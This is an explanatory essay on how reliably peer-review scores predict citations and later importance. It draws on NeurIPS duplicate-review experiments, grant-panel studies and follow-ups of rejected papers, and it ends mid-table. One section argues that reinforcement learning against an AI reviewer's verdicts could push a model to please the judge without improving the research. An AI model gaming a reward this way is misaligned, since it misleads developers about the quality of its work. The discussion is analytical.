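# How well peer review predicts scientific impact, and what that means for AI judges of research

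## What a research judge has to predict

Peer review is the assessment of research by other researchers in the same field. Journals and conferences use it to choose which papers to publish, and funding agencies use it to choose which proposals to fund. In the last few years, developers have built AI systems that propose hypotheses, run experiments and write papers. These developers need to tell good output from bad long before anyone knows its value. Some have a language model review the output using the forms and criteria of peer review. How far they can trust such a judge depends partly on how well human reviewers' scores have predicted the impact of research done by people.

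The information scientist Nitin Verma notes in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (2026) that graduate students, postdoctoral scholars and junior professors do much of the peer reviewing, nearly always without pay. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) received nearly 29,000 papers for its 2026 conference and had a programme committee of 28,000 people.

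A conference paper usually goes to a handful of reviewers, who each write comments and fill in a form. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used a typical machine learning form, with scores from 1 to 4 for quality, clarity, significance and originality, 1 to 6 overall, and 1 to 5 for the reviewer's confidence. A more senior researcher then weighs the reviews and recommends acceptance or rejection. Grant review works much like this, except that reviewers judge a plan instead of finished work. At the US National Institutes of Health, panel members score proposals from 1 (best) to 9, and the scores strongly influence which proposals get funded.

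Only part of peer review is forecasting. Scoring a paper's clarity or catching an error in a proof is useful but requires no prediction, while a score for significance is at least partly a guess about the future. Church, Chandrasekar and colleagues (2024), in *Is Peer-Reviewing Worth the Effort?*, treat review as a forecast of citations and admit that this assumption may be controversial, since nobody has defined the reviewer's task very well. Still, a committee with four times as many papers as places has to choose some of them, and its choices can turn out well or badly.

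A judge's predictions can be checked against three outcomes. Citations by later papers show how much other researchers noticed and used a paper. Replication, which means repeating the study with new data, tests whether the finding holds. Later importance is what the paper contributed to its field, as shown by prizes, experts' judgements years afterwards, or the lines of work it opened.

Church and colleagues point out that textbooks, surveys, datasets and software tools attract many citations, though they don't necessarily report a discovery. In *Response to ASAP Request for Information*, a letter to two US senators, Kapoor and Narayanan (2025) cite evidence that researchers who adopt AI receive three times as many citations as their peers, and that AI-assisted research moves towards data-rich problems and away from new questions. Programmable Mutter's *AI is great for scientists. Perhaps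 it's not so great for science* reports the same pattern, but warns that the link between AI use and career success is an association and doesn't establish the cause. Even so, a judge that predicted citations perfectly could miss that research was moving away from new questions.

### Reliability and predictive validity

A score can fail in two ways. Reviewers of the same paper may disagree, which is a failure of reliability, or they may agree but be wrong about the paper's later impact, which is a failure of predictive validity. Suppose four reviewers score the same five papers out of 10, and someone counts each paper's citations ten years later. The numbers are invented.

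| Paper | Reviewer 1 | Reviewer 2 | Reviewer 3 | Reviewer 4 | Citations after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 20 |
| B | 7 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 50 |
| C | 6 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 10 |
| D | 4 | 5 | 8 | 6 | 30 |
| E | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 25 |

Reviewers 1 and 2 never differ by more than a point, which an editor would find reassuring, but their average score has almost no relation to the citations. Reviewers 3 and 4 disagree about papers A and D, but both put paper B at or near the top, and their average predicts the citations fairly well.

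The correlation coefficient, written *r*, measures this. We compute it by multiplying each paper's deviation from the average on one measure by its deviation on the other, averaging these products over all the papers, and dividing by both standard deviations. The result lies between −1 and 1. At 1 the points fall on a rising straight line, and at 0 there is no straight-line relation. The scores of Reviewers 1 and 2 correlate at 0.94 with each other, and their average correlates at about −0.01 with citations. For Reviewers 3 and 4, the correlations are 0.42 and 0.67.

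Squaring *r* gives the share of the variation in one measure that a linear fit to the other accounts for, so a correlation of 0.3 accounts for 9%. Such a correlation is slightly more useful than that figure suggests. If both measures follow a bell curve, a judge whose scores correlate at 0.3 with the outcome picks the better of two random papers about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. At a correlation of 0.5 the judge is right 67% of the time, and at 0.8, 80%.

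Citation counts are far from a bell curve, so a low correlation can accompany a meaningful difference in averages. Church and colleagues collected yearly citation counts for 3,710 computational linguistics papers from 2016. A paper's count in 2017 correlated at 0.64 with its count in 2023, which is strong for a six-year forecast. Acceptance at the field's main conference, which is decided by peer review, correlated at only 0.07 with citations in 2019. Yet in the fourth year after publication, main-conference papers averaged 18.7 citations, compared with 9.9 for all the papers and 3.8 for workshop papers. The correlation is tiny because only a tenth of the papers appeared at the main conference and a few enormously cited papers account for most of the variation. In this study, early citations predicted later citations better than acceptance did, but a committee that must decide before others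 have read the paper doesn't have them.

Reliability also limits validity. Researchers often report reliability as an intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between papers rather than between reviewers. Random disagreement can't predict anything, so a score's correlation with an outcome can be no higher than the square root of the score's reliability. If half the variation is noise, which is roughly what the machine-learning conference NeurIPS found when two committees reviewed the same papers, the maximum correlation is about 0.71. Averaging scores from more reviewers raises this maximum, but the actual correlation may still be far below it.

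### Quick rewards and slow outcomes

Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error. The model produces an output, and a person, a program or another model gives it a numerical score called the reward. An algorithm then adjusts the model to make outputs with high rewards more likely, so over many rounds the model gets better at whatever earns reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Verma describes as part of how companies prepare chatbots, the reward is based on which of several answers annotators prefer.

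The method works best where a program can check the answer at once. A proof checker can check a formal proof, and a unit test, a short program that runs a piece of code and compares the result with the right one, can check the code. Parts of AI research can be checked this way too. Kirgis and colleagues list tasks in which an agent tries to improve one fixed measurement, such as the speed at which a small language model trains, and a verifier scores the result. Agents have beaten human experts on several of these tasks.

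Other research offers no such check. An agent has no score to improve when it must choose a hypothesis, decide what evidence would settle a question, or notice that an approach has failed and start again. It may take decades to learn whether the research mattered, which is too long for a training run to use the outcome as its reward. *Could AI slow science?* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) cites an analysis by the economist Matt Clancy, which found that in 1970, 90% of the discoveries that won a Nobel Prize had appeared in the previous twenty years, and that by 2015 the share had fallen to 50%.

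A model reviewer is a language model that reads a proposal or a paper and scores it, or says which of two is better. It can do this in minutes. It often uses a rubric, a written list of criteria such as "the baselines are appropriate" or "the conclusions follow from the results", and the grade is the sum or average of the item scores. MLR-Bench, one of the tests listed by Kirgis and colleagues, grades research on 201 workshop topics this way, both stage by stage and as complete manuscripts. Developers can use the same kind of grade as a reward for open-ended research.

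How such a judge behaves depends a good deal on its set-up. Verma gave six OpenAI models, the newest of them GPT-5, 137 manuscripts from a 2017 computational linguistics conference, along with the conference's reviewer guidelines, and asked for scores from 1 to 5 on nine criteria. Four of the models accepted nearly every paper and the other two accepted about two-thirds, while the conference had accepted fewer than a quarter. In contrast, the agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied sent their drafts to AI reviewers through dozens of rounds and never got an acceptance, and those reviews raised many of the faults that human experts found later. A lenient judge can still provide a useful training signal if its ranking of papers is related to their outcomes, and a judge that scores every paper two points too high may still rank them correctly.

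### The argument in steps

The case against using such verdicts as rewards runs as follows.

1. Reviewers' scores predict citations, replication and later importance only weakly. This is an empirical claim, and the answer may differ by field and by outcome.
2. Developers train model reviewers on human reviews, or judge them good when their scores agree with human scores. This is also empirical, a claim about how people build these systems.
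3. A model reviewer built in this way predicts outcomes no better than the human reviewers do. This is an inference from steps 1 and 2, and experiments can test it.
4. Reinforcement learning raises the reward by any route open to it, including changes that please the judge and leave the research no better. That such routes exist is empirical, and so is how soon a model finds them.
5. Rewarding the verdicts therefore improves approval more surely than it improves science. This is the conclusion.

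Step 3 is the easiest to challenge. A model trained on thousands of reviews may learn what reviewers think on average, without the moods and quirks of any one reviewer, which would make it a better forecaster than the people it imitates. A developer can also avoid step 2 by training the judge on what happened to old papers instead of on their reviews.

The conclusion is also weaker than it may look, because it only compares two gains, and both could be real. If scores have any positive relation to outcomes, choosing high-scoring work should help somewhat, at least until overoptimisation begins. That is the point at which optimising a proxy further stops helping the real goal or harms it.

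### Who makes the argument and who rejects it

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, is about how quickly AI changes society. A restatement in their newsletter of the same name stresses the long causal chain between a more capable system and its effects in the world. The essay's discussion of feedback is also relevant to research judges. It contrasts AlphaZero, a program that mastered board games within hours by playing against itself, with self-driving cars, which took over two decades because each round of improvement required more driving on real roads. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* interprets this as a general assumption that progress in many domains must wait for feedback from use. The essay also criticizes AI researchers for herding around popular ideas, and gives the example of neural networks, which the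 field sidelined for decades. A judge trained on the opinions of those years would presumably have given neural networks lower scores.

In *Could AI slow science?*, Narayanan and Kapoor go further. They argue that true progress "can only be identified retrospectively", too late for decisions about hiring and promotion, and that scientists would game any single measure of progress once it became a target. These arguments are nearly the same as steps 1 and 4, but they concern human careers instead of reinforcement learning. Kirgis and colleagues, including Narayanan and Kapoor, make another version of step 1 when they call peer review "a weak measure of research ability". They are criticizing developers who submit AI-written papers to conferences and report the acceptances. Using a reviewer's verdict as a training reward goes beyond that practice and needs its own evidence.

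*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts very rapid AI progress, is the sharpest reply to the essay. It rejects the idea that slow feedback limits how fast AI can progress. It argues that a teenager learns to drive in a few months, so the twenty years that self-driving cars needed show only that current AI learns too little from each example, which can improve. Applied to research, this would mean that a future model could acquire good judgement from a small number of known outcomes, much as a doctoral student does. The argument has some force because the outcomes of a great many old papers are already known. It has less force for new kinds of work, because learning more from each example doesn't make their outcomes known any sooner. The AI Futures Project does agree with the essay that conformity is a possible risk for AI research.

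A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum raised a different objection, that *Could AI slow science?* describes language models like those of July 2025, while the optimists are talking about very different future systems. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, is a reluctant optimist. In *Automating AI Research*, Clark (2026) writes that he now expects AI research to be automated end to end. If he is right, either good enough judges will appear or AI research can largely manage without them.

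The second possibility is plausible because much of AI engineering comes down to a number that a program can check. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves expect quick progress wherever results can be verified, in AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. But they doubt that improving such numbers will lead to broad self-improvement, because choosing the question and knowing when to abandon it still require judgement.

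## Experiments that review the same work twice

The simplest way to measure reliability is to have two groups review the same papers separately and compare their decisions. In 2014 the NeurIPS programme chairs, Cortes and Lawrence, did this with about a tenth of their 1,678 submissions. They randomly divided the reviewers into two committees, and each committee judged the chosen papers without seeing the other's reviews. The conference accepted any of these papers that either committee wanted. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) looks back on the experiment.

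A few papers dropped out, leaving 166. The numbers in brackets are what we would expect if each committee had accepted a quarter of the papers at random.

| | Committee 1 accepted | Committee 1 rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Committee 2 accepted | 22 (10.4) | 22 (31.1) |
| Committee 2 rejected | 21 (31.1) | 101 (93.4) |

The committees disagreed on 43 papers, or 25.9%, compared with 37.5% if they had decided at random. (The main text of the retrospective gives 25.0%, but its appendix has the right figure.) The disagreement rate was roughly what people expected. Before the results came out, Cortes had guessed 25% and Lawrence 20%, and the median guess on a public forecasting site was around 30%.

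The committees' disagreement over accepted papers, shown in the same table, drew more attention. Committee 2 rejected 21 of the 43 papers that Committee 1 accepted, and Committee 1 rejected 22 of the 44 that Committee 2 accepted. A second run would therefore have replaced about half the accepted papers, compared with three-quarters if the committees had chosen at random. John Langford, who had helped run another machine learning conference, called this share "arbitrariness" in a post for Communications of the ACM and put it at about 60%, versus 78% for random selection. His figure is higher because he used the whole conference's acceptance rate of 22%, while the two committees accepted about 26% of the papers they both reviewed.

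The "half" figure is quite uncertain because each committee accepted only 43 or 44 papers. Cortes and Lawrence estimate that a second committee would accept between 38% and 64% of the papers the first accepted. Rejections were more consistent, and the other committee would also have rejected about 82% of the papers that one committee rejected.

The committees' average scores had a moderate correlation of 0.55, about what one would expect from their decisions. If the averages follow a bell curve and each committee accepts the top quarter, a correlation of 0.55 means the second committee accepts about 51% of the papers the first accepted. Many papers score close to the cut-off, so a small change in score can reverse the decision.

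Reviewers also had to say whether each paper could have a major impact on part of the field or was unlikely to have much. The two committees' averages on this question correlated at only 0.27. This was the closest question on the form to a forecast, and it was much less reliable than the overall score, probably in part because two possible answers give a coarser measure than a ten-point scale.

### Quality, offset and opinion

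To find out where the disagreement came from, Cortes and Lawrence split each score into three parts:

*y* = *f* + *b* + *e*

Here *y* is the score one reviewer gives one paper. The paper's term, *f*, is the same for all its reviewers. The reviewer's offset, *b*, is the same for every paper they review, so a harsh reviewer has a negative *b*. The remainder, *e*, is this reviewer's individual opinion of this paper.

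They fitted the model to around 6,000 scores and estimated a variance of 1.28 for *f*, 0.24 for *b* and 1.27 for *e*. Most reviewers read four papers, so the chairs could estimate how harsh or generous each reviewer was and correct for it, a step known as calibration. A calibrated score consists of *f* + *e*. The paper accounts for 1.28 / (1.28 + 1.27), or 0.502, of that score's variance, and individual opinion accounts for the rest.

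Two calibrated scores for the same paper typically differ by about 1.6 points on the ten-point scale. At NeurIPS, a 7 meant "good paper, accept" and a 5 meant marginally below the acceptance threshold, so a gap of that size can easily separate a reviewer who favors accepting the paper from one who opposes it.

In the model, *f* is only what the reviewers' scores for a paper have in common, so what Cortes and Lawrence call the paper's "objective quality" would include any prejudice that the reviewers all shared.

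The chairs also take the fitted 0.502 to be consistent with the observed 0.55, but 0.502 is the expected correlation between two single reviewers, while 0.55 is the correlation between two averages. Averages should agree better because individual differences in opinion partly cancel out. With three reviewers on each side, the model implies a correlation of 1.28 / (1.28 + 1.27/3), or 0.75. In the chairs' own simulation with three reviewers, the second committee accepts a little over 60% of the first committee's papers, also more than they observed. They point out that this gap could be due to chance because so few papers were accepted. Chance is a weaker explanation for the correlation, because 0.55 is about three standard errors below 0.75. Perhaps reviewers on the same committee influenced one another, or the area chairs, who oversee the reviewing of each paper, chose people with similar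 tastes. Either would make reviewers agree more within a committee than across committees.

### Did growth make review more arbitrary?

By 2021 NeurIPS had 9,122 submissions, more than five times as many as in 2014, and researchers often complained that its reviewing had become noisier. That year's programme chairs repeated the 2014 experiment on a larger scale, without telling the reviewers. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports the results.

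| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers reviewed twice | 166 | 882 |
| Accepted by both committees | 22 | 99 |
| Accepted by only one | 43 | 203 |
| Accepted by neither | 101 | 580 |
| Split decisions | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Split decisions expected at random | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49% | 51% |
| Correlation between average scores | 0.55 | 0.586 |

The 580 papers in the 2021 column include 118 that their authors withdrew after seeing the first reviews.

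There is no sign that growth made the process more arbitrary. The committees agreed slightly more in 2021 than in 2014, relative to random decisions, though the 2014 sample is too small to rule out a modest change in either direction. Discussion made little difference to agreement, as the correlation between the two committees was 0.575 when the first reviews came out and 0.586 at the end.

The two committees agreed least about which papers were the best. NeurIPS gives its most highly regarded papers a talk, either a full "oral" or a shorter "spotlight". One committee chose 29 papers for talks and the other chose 25, but only three papers were on both lists. If the conference had accepted only papers chosen for talks, a second run would have replaced 89% of them, compared with 97% if the choices were random. The chairs report on the NeurIPS blog that each committee rejected outright more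 than half of the other's spotlights. The committees considered breadth of interest as well as scores, so these choices may be more subjective than ordinary acceptances. Still, a developer who wants an AI judge to find the best few outputs among thousands is asking it to make the same kind of decision.

When the two committees disagreed on a paper, the chairs showed both sets of reviews to the area chairs and senior area chairs, and received comments on 99 of the 203 papers. In 48% of the responses, the respondent said the paper was borderline and there had been no real disagreement. Another 45% stood by the original decision, and the remaining 7% thought the other committee had been right. Some committees had found an incorrect proof, a flawed method or very similar earlier work that the other had missed. More careful reading could have prevented these errors.

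More careful reading wouldn't remove all the disagreement. Co-authors presumably knew their work better than any reviewer did, but when they ranked their joint papers in a companion survey, they disagreed about which was better roughly a third of the time.

The 2021 experiment probably overstates the inconsistency a little. Some authors put more effort into answering whichever set of reviews looked more promising, and for 50 papers they replied only to the more favourable set. This could have made the two verdicts differ more often, although only two of those 50 papers were accepted.

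### Journals and grant panels

Agreement between reviewers is also low at journals, not only at machine learning conferences, where reviews are hurried and reviewers are often junior. Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel (2010), in *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews*, combined 48 studies that covered 19,443 manuscripts, including some conference abstracts. The average reliability of a single reviewer was 0.34, or 0.23 when they gave large studies more weight. The average Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when reviewers agree as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree, was 0.17.

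Larger studies tended to find less agreement. Bornmann and colleagues suspect publication bias, with small studies published mainly when they found high agreement. If so, the true average is probably below 0.34. Agreement did not clearly differ between the natural and social sciences, and hiding the authors' names from reviewers had no clear effect on it.

Grant reviewers may agree even less. In an experiment that copied the procedures of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), experienced reviewers sat on one of four mock panels, and every panel scored the same pool of real applications. *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017) reports the results as Krippendorff's alpha, another measure on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Before discussion, agreement among individual reviewers was 0.08. After discussion, agreement within panels rose to 0.67, but agreement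 between panels was −0.05. Because each panel had settled on a different view, an agency that looked only at one panel's final scores would have thought its reviewers fairly reliable.

In 2018 the same team published a closer analysis of 43 reviewers' ratings and written critiques of 25 applications. The reviewers didn't agree on the scores or on the applications' strengths and weaknesses. They also differed in how they turned a given number of strengths and weaknesses into a score.

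The choice of applications may explain much of the zero agreement. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021), in *When zero may not be zero*, point out that all the applications were of high quality. If all the proposals are good, they differ less from one another while the reviewers' individual opinions vary as much as before, so reliability falls. In the NeurIPS data, with all submissions included, *f* has a variance of 1.28 and the reliability is 0.50. If we kept only a narrow band of good papers, so that the variance of *f* fell to a quarter of that while the variance from reviewers' individual opinions stayed at 1.27, the reliability would be 0.32 / (0.32 + 1.27), or 0.20.

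Erosheva and colleagues tested the idea on real scores from the full range of submissions to NIH and to the American Institute of Biological Sciences. When they kept only the top proposals, fewer than a fifth of the total, they were quite likely to estimate zero agreement between reviewers, even though reviewers agreed somewhat across the whole range. The mock panels therefore suggest that grant reviewers struggle to rank strong proposals, which is the hard part of the job when money is short, but give little reason to think reviewers can't tell a strong proposal from a very weak one.

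The selection of good proposals doesn't fully explain the low agreement. In another experiment, 412 scientists reviewed 48 NIH proposals, half of which had won funding, and agreement was low on every one of the agency's criteria. For comparison, *Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review* cites reliabilities for average ratings of 0.18 to 0.37 at the US National Science Foundation and 0.38 to 0.55 at the Austrian Science Fund.

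It isn't clear what would raise these figures. In *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) analysed 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders for links between disagreement and the reviewers' experience, expertise and similarity to one another, among other factors. They found several, but most of the effects were small. Bornmann and colleagues describe a more promising trial, in which a few expert readers each reviewed all the proposals in their own part of a subject, so every reader compared the same set. With an average of 4.3 readers, reliability reached 0.88, though this was for ratings of the researchers, not their proposals.

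### What averaging can fix

Adding reviewers is the obvious remedy for individual opinion. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the gain. If one reviewer has reliability *R*, the average of *k* independent reviewers has reliability

*kR* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*R*).

*Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) analysed the scores of 8,655 submissions to the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), another large machine learning conference. A single reviewer had an ICC of 0.327, and papers had an average of 4.05 reviewers. With these figures, the formula gives (4.05 × 0.327) / (1 + 3.05 × 0.327) = 1.324 / 1.997 = 0.663.

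If each NeurIPS committee had three reviewers per paper, the correlations between committees imply a reliability of about 0.3 for a single reviewer in both 2014 and 2021. That is close to the ICLR figure and to the average that Bornmann and colleagues found for reviews written decades earlier.

The next table applies the formula to the ICLR figure for different numbers of reviewers. The last column is the highest correlation any predictor could reach with the reviewers' average score.

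| Reviewers | Reliability of the average | Highest possible correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| 4.05 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| 8 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| 20 | 0.91 | 0.95 |

To see where this maximum comes from, write the average score as *T* + *E*. *T* is the opinion that reviewers in general share about the paper, and *E* is what remains of the personal opinions of the four people who happened to review it. A predictor that has only the paper to go on can't know *E*, because it depends on who the reviewers were. The best it can do is to reproduce *T* exactly. *T* and *E* are unrelated, so the correlation between *T* and the average is

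Var(*T*) / √(Var(*T*) × Var(*T* + *E*)) = √(Var(*T*) / Var(*T* + *E*)).

The fraction under the last root is the reliability of the average. Its square root is √0.663, or about 0.81.

So a model reviewer whose scores correlated at 0.6 with the ICLR averages would have reached about three-quarters of the maximum possible correlation. That maximum depends on the sample. It was 0.95 for the 232 papers on which Huang and Zhou tested their model reviewers, which they had chosen to cover the whole scale from terrible to excellent. A correlation of 0.6 on those papers would be less impressive than the same correlation on ordinary submissions.

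A second panel of four people would correlate with the first at only 0.66, because its average contains personal opinions too. A model that had learnt the shared opinion perfectly would therefore predict a panel's average better than another human panel could.

Averaging relies on reviewers' errors being independent. It can't remove an error they all make, and the formula counts such an error as part of *T*.

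### Consistent decisions can be wrong

Perfect agreement is easy to achieve if nothing else matters. Cortes and Lawrence imagine two committees that both choose papers by the number of references in them. Langford suggests accepting every paper whose file has a digital fingerprint ending in certain digits. Either rule would make the committees agree completely without considering merit. An experiment with duplicate reviews couldn't expose such a rule, because it compares decisions only with each other, not with outcomes. Among the papers that NeurIPS accepted in 2014, higher review scores were not associated with more citations.

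Some disagreement between reviewers may be useful. Bornmann and colleagues cite the view that very high agreement means an editor has chosen reviewers who are too alike. A specialist and a generalist will probably give a paper different scores, but the editor may learn more about the paper from them than from two specialists who agree.

Cortes and Lawrence also argue that, since committees will make mistakes, it may be better for them to make different ones. Suppose a good but unusual paper has a 50% chance of acceptance at each conference, and the decisions are independent. Its chance of being accepted within three submissions is 87.5%. If instead every committee has the same misconception about that kind of work, they all reject the paper, and its authors may well give up on the idea. The inconsistent system wastes a lot of people's time, but it loses fewer good papers of this kind.

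The same reasoning applies to a developer who uses one model to judge thousands of AI-written papers, since any blind spot in that model will affect all of them. Using several models would help only if their mistakes differed, and Huang and Zhou cite evidence that AI reviewers agree with one another too much.

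## Follow-up studies of papers: review scores and later citations

In 2021, Cortes and Lawrence compared the review scores of papers submitted to NeurIPS 2014 with the papers' citation counts. They included submissions from the whole conference, not only the 166 papers that both committees had reviewed.

NeurIPS had presented 414 of its 1,678 submissions. To trace the other 1,264, the chairs searched Semantic Scholar, a database of academic papers, for papers with similar titles that listed the submission's contact author. They found 680. Of these, 427 had been published, including 72 at AAAI's conference, 57 at a conference on AI and statistics and 15 at a later NeurIPS. Another 177 were available only on arXiv, a site where researchers post papers without peer review, and 76 only as PDFs elsewhere online.

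Cortes and Lawrence added one to each paper's citation count and took the logarithm, so that a few very highly cited papers would not dominate the result. They then correlated these values with the reviewers' average scores.

| Papers | Average score for | Correlation with log citations |
|---|---|---|
| 414 accepted | Quality | 0.051 |
| 414 accepted | Impact | 0.16 |
| 414 accepted | Reviewer's confidence | 0.25 |
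| 680 rejected | Quality | 0.22 |

The reported uncertainty on the first correlation is ±0.049, about one standard error for a sample of 414, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from −0.05 to 0.15. If two accepted papers were picked at random, the one with the higher quality score would be the more cited about 52% of the time.

Lawrence (2024), in *Revisiting the Revisit of the 2014 NeurIPS Experiment*, repeated the comparison with three more years of citations, up to May 2024. He again describes very little correlation between scores and citations among accepted papers, and a slight upward trend among rejected ones. The chairs had asked reviewers to distinguish good papers from outstanding ones. On their ten-point scale, an 8 meant the top half of accepted papers, a 9 the top 15%, and a 10 the top 5% ("a seminal paper for the ages").

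The impact score predicted citations better than the quality score did (a correlation of 0.16 versus 0.05), even though the two committees' average impact scores had correlated with each other at only 0.27. If the impact score was equally reliable among accepted papers, removing its noise would raise its correlation with citations to 0.16 / √0.27, or about 0.31. Reviewers may forecast impact better when asked to, but with 414 papers, chance could account for much of the difference between the two scores.

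Reviewers' confidence was the best predictor of the three, although it isn't a judgement of merit. Lawrence suggests that clear, elegant papers make reviewers more confident and attract more citations. A popular topic could have the same effect. The top confidence score was for reviewers who knew the relevant literature very well, and a popular topic has more of these people, who together write more papers that might cite the one under review. An AI judge trained to predict citations could learn to reward clarity or popularity instead of research quality.

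### The effect of studying only accepted papers

Accepted papers have similar scores because the conference mostly chose them for their high scores. When scores vary less, they can account for less of the variation in citations, so the correlation shrinks. This effect, called range restriction, occurs even if one extra point predicts the same increase in citations for a strong paper as for a weak one.

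When the relation between scores and log citations is a straight line, the correlation within a selected group is

*r*ₛ = *ru* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²).

Here *r* is the correlation over all submissions, and *u* is the standard deviation of scores in the selected group divided by the standard deviation over all submissions. Suppose *r* is 0.25 and the scores follow a bell curve. NeurIPS accepted about a quarter of its submissions, and for the top quarter of a bell curve *u* is 0.49. The correlation among accepted papers is then

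(0.25 × 0.49) / √(1 − 0.0625 + 0.0625 × 0.24) = 0.123 / 0.976 = 0.13.

The bottom three-quarters keep more of the spread, with *u* at 0.73, so the same calculation gives 0.19 for rejected papers.

| | Expected if the overall correlation is 0.25 | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted papers | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| Rejected papers | 0.19 | 0.22 |

A single overall correlation of 0.25 therefore fits both results fairly well. The observed correlation is about one and a half standard errors below the expected value for accepted papers and about one standard error above it for rejected papers. If the overall correlation is 0.25, range restriction explains 0.12 of the drop to 0.05 among accepted papers, and the remaining 0.08 could easily be chance.

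The accepted papers alone can't confirm this. Running the formula backwards from 0.051 gives an overall correlation of 0.10, with a plausible range from −0.09 to 0.29. These 414 papers are enough to rule out a strong relation between scores and citations, but not to tell a modest one from none.

Agreement between reviewers also shrinks among the best papers, as it did among the strong grant proposals. Under the formula, the two committees' correlation falls from 0.55 to 0.31 when only the papers in the top quarter of one committee's scores are counted. If other reviewers' opinions of these papers match the first committee's scores this loosely, a close match with citations seven years later would be surprising.

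The formula assumes that the conference accepts papers strictly by score. In practice, area chairs also accept some papers with middling scores because they see merit that the scores don't reflect. If the area chairs are often right, those papers get more citations than their scores suggest, which lowers the correlation among accepted papers further. But accepting them also leaves more variation in the accepted papers' scores, which makes range restriction weaker.

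The figure for rejected papers leaves out the 584 that Cortes and Lawrence couldn't trace. If these were mostly low-scoring papers that their authors had abandoned, counting them as uncited would strengthen the correlation.

### Does acceptance itself bring citations?

Lawrence pooled the accepted and rejected papers, which avoids range restriction, and the correlation looked strong. But he warns against trusting it, because presenting a paper at the conference may raise its citations.

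The effect of acceptance on citations could be large enough to create a correlation between scores and citations even if scores contained no information about a paper's future. If the conference accepted the top-scoring quarter of submissions, and acceptance raised log citations by half a standard deviation (roughly a doubling for machine learning papers), such scores would correlate at about 0.16 with log citations over all submissions. If acceptance added a full standard deviation, the correlation would be 0.29.

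The 2014 experiment could have measured this effect if the conference had accepted a random half of the 43 disputed papers instead of all of them.

Papers can be cited often without a journal's approval. Church and colleagues counted citations in the fourth year after publication for papers from 2016. Papers on bioRxiv, a site for biology preprints, averaged 14.1, and papers in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* averaged 14.6. This doesn't show that journals add nothing, because many preprints later appear in journals, and biologists who posted preprints in 2016 may not have been typical.

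Comparing accepted with rejected papers tends to make reviewers look better than they are, while studying only accepted papers makes them look worse. Following the rejected papers avoids most of the first problem and some of the second. It is still an imperfect test, because a paper that narrowly misses one good journal may well be published in another.

### Journals whose rejected papers researchers followed

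The most favourable results come from economics. *What Do Editors Maximize?* (Card and DellaVigna, 2020) matched anonymised submissions at four leading economics journals to their later citations. It found that referees' recommendations strongly predicted citations and that editors followed them closely. The analysis started from a simple model in which editors accept the papers with the highest expected quality and citations measure quality without bias. It then allowed for different standards for different papers, systematic gaps between citations and quality, and a direct effect of publication on citations.

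Economists often post drafts before publication, so Card and DellaVigna could also see how many citations the rejected papers received. Clancy reports in *What does peer review know?* that papers with better recommendations were more likely to be among the 2% most cited. Even among rejected papers, those with better referee scores got more citations, a difference that publication in these journals can't explain.

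Review scores can be a "strong predictor" in this sense without being highly correlated with citations. If the correlation is 0.25 and citations vary as widely as they do in machine learning, papers in the top tenth by score typically get about three times as many citations as those in the bottom tenth. An editor would find that difference useful, though the two groups would still overlap a great deal.

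The evidence from medicine is more mixed. Siler, Lee and Bero (2014), in *Measuring the effectiveness of scientific gatekeeping*, traced 1,008 manuscripts submitted to *Annals of Internal Medicine*, *The BMJ* and *The Lancet* in 2003 and 2004. They concluded that editors and reviewers had generally made good decisions about what to promote and what to reject. Manuscripts that editors rejected without review later received fewer citations than those they sent to reviewers.

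The journals did much worse with the most successful papers. Legally Sociable's *Many top-cited papers initially rejected by good journals* (2014), a blog post about the study, quotes Siler as being shocked that the 14 most cited papers had all been rejected, one of them twice.

Elite medical journals reject nearly everything, so they could easily have rejected all of the top 14 papers by chance. If they accepted 5% of manuscripts by lottery, this would happen about half the time. If their judgements correlated at 0.25 with log citations, it would still happen about one time in ten. The result suggests that the journals were poor at finding the most successful papers, but it doesn't show that they were biased against them, and 14 papers are too few to tell how poor the journals were.

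### Authors' rankings of their own papers

An experiment at the 2023 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) suggests that authors have some idea which of their papers will be cited most, so predicting this may not be impossible, even though reviewers can't pick out the most cited papers. Just after the submission deadline, the experimenters asked authors with more than one submission to rank their papers by quality. 1,342 authors ranked 2,592 papers, about 40% of the conference's submissions.

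In *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers* (2025), Su, Collina and colleagues counted these papers' citations from July 2023 to November 2024. They found usable records for 1,527 papers by 797 authors. The papers that authors had ranked first averaged 20 citations, twice as many as those they had ranked last.

To compare authors' judgments with reviewers', Su and colleagues studied 280 authors with several accepted papers and 343 with several rejected papers. For each author, they compared the citations of the papers the author ranked highest and lowest, then the citations of the papers reviewers scored highest and lowest. There are two sets of scores because reviewers could change theirs after reading the author's reply (the rebuttal).

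| Average citations | Accepted, highest | Accepted, lowest | Rejected, highest | Rejected, lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By the author's ranking | 27.4 | 13.8 | 12.4 | 6.4 |
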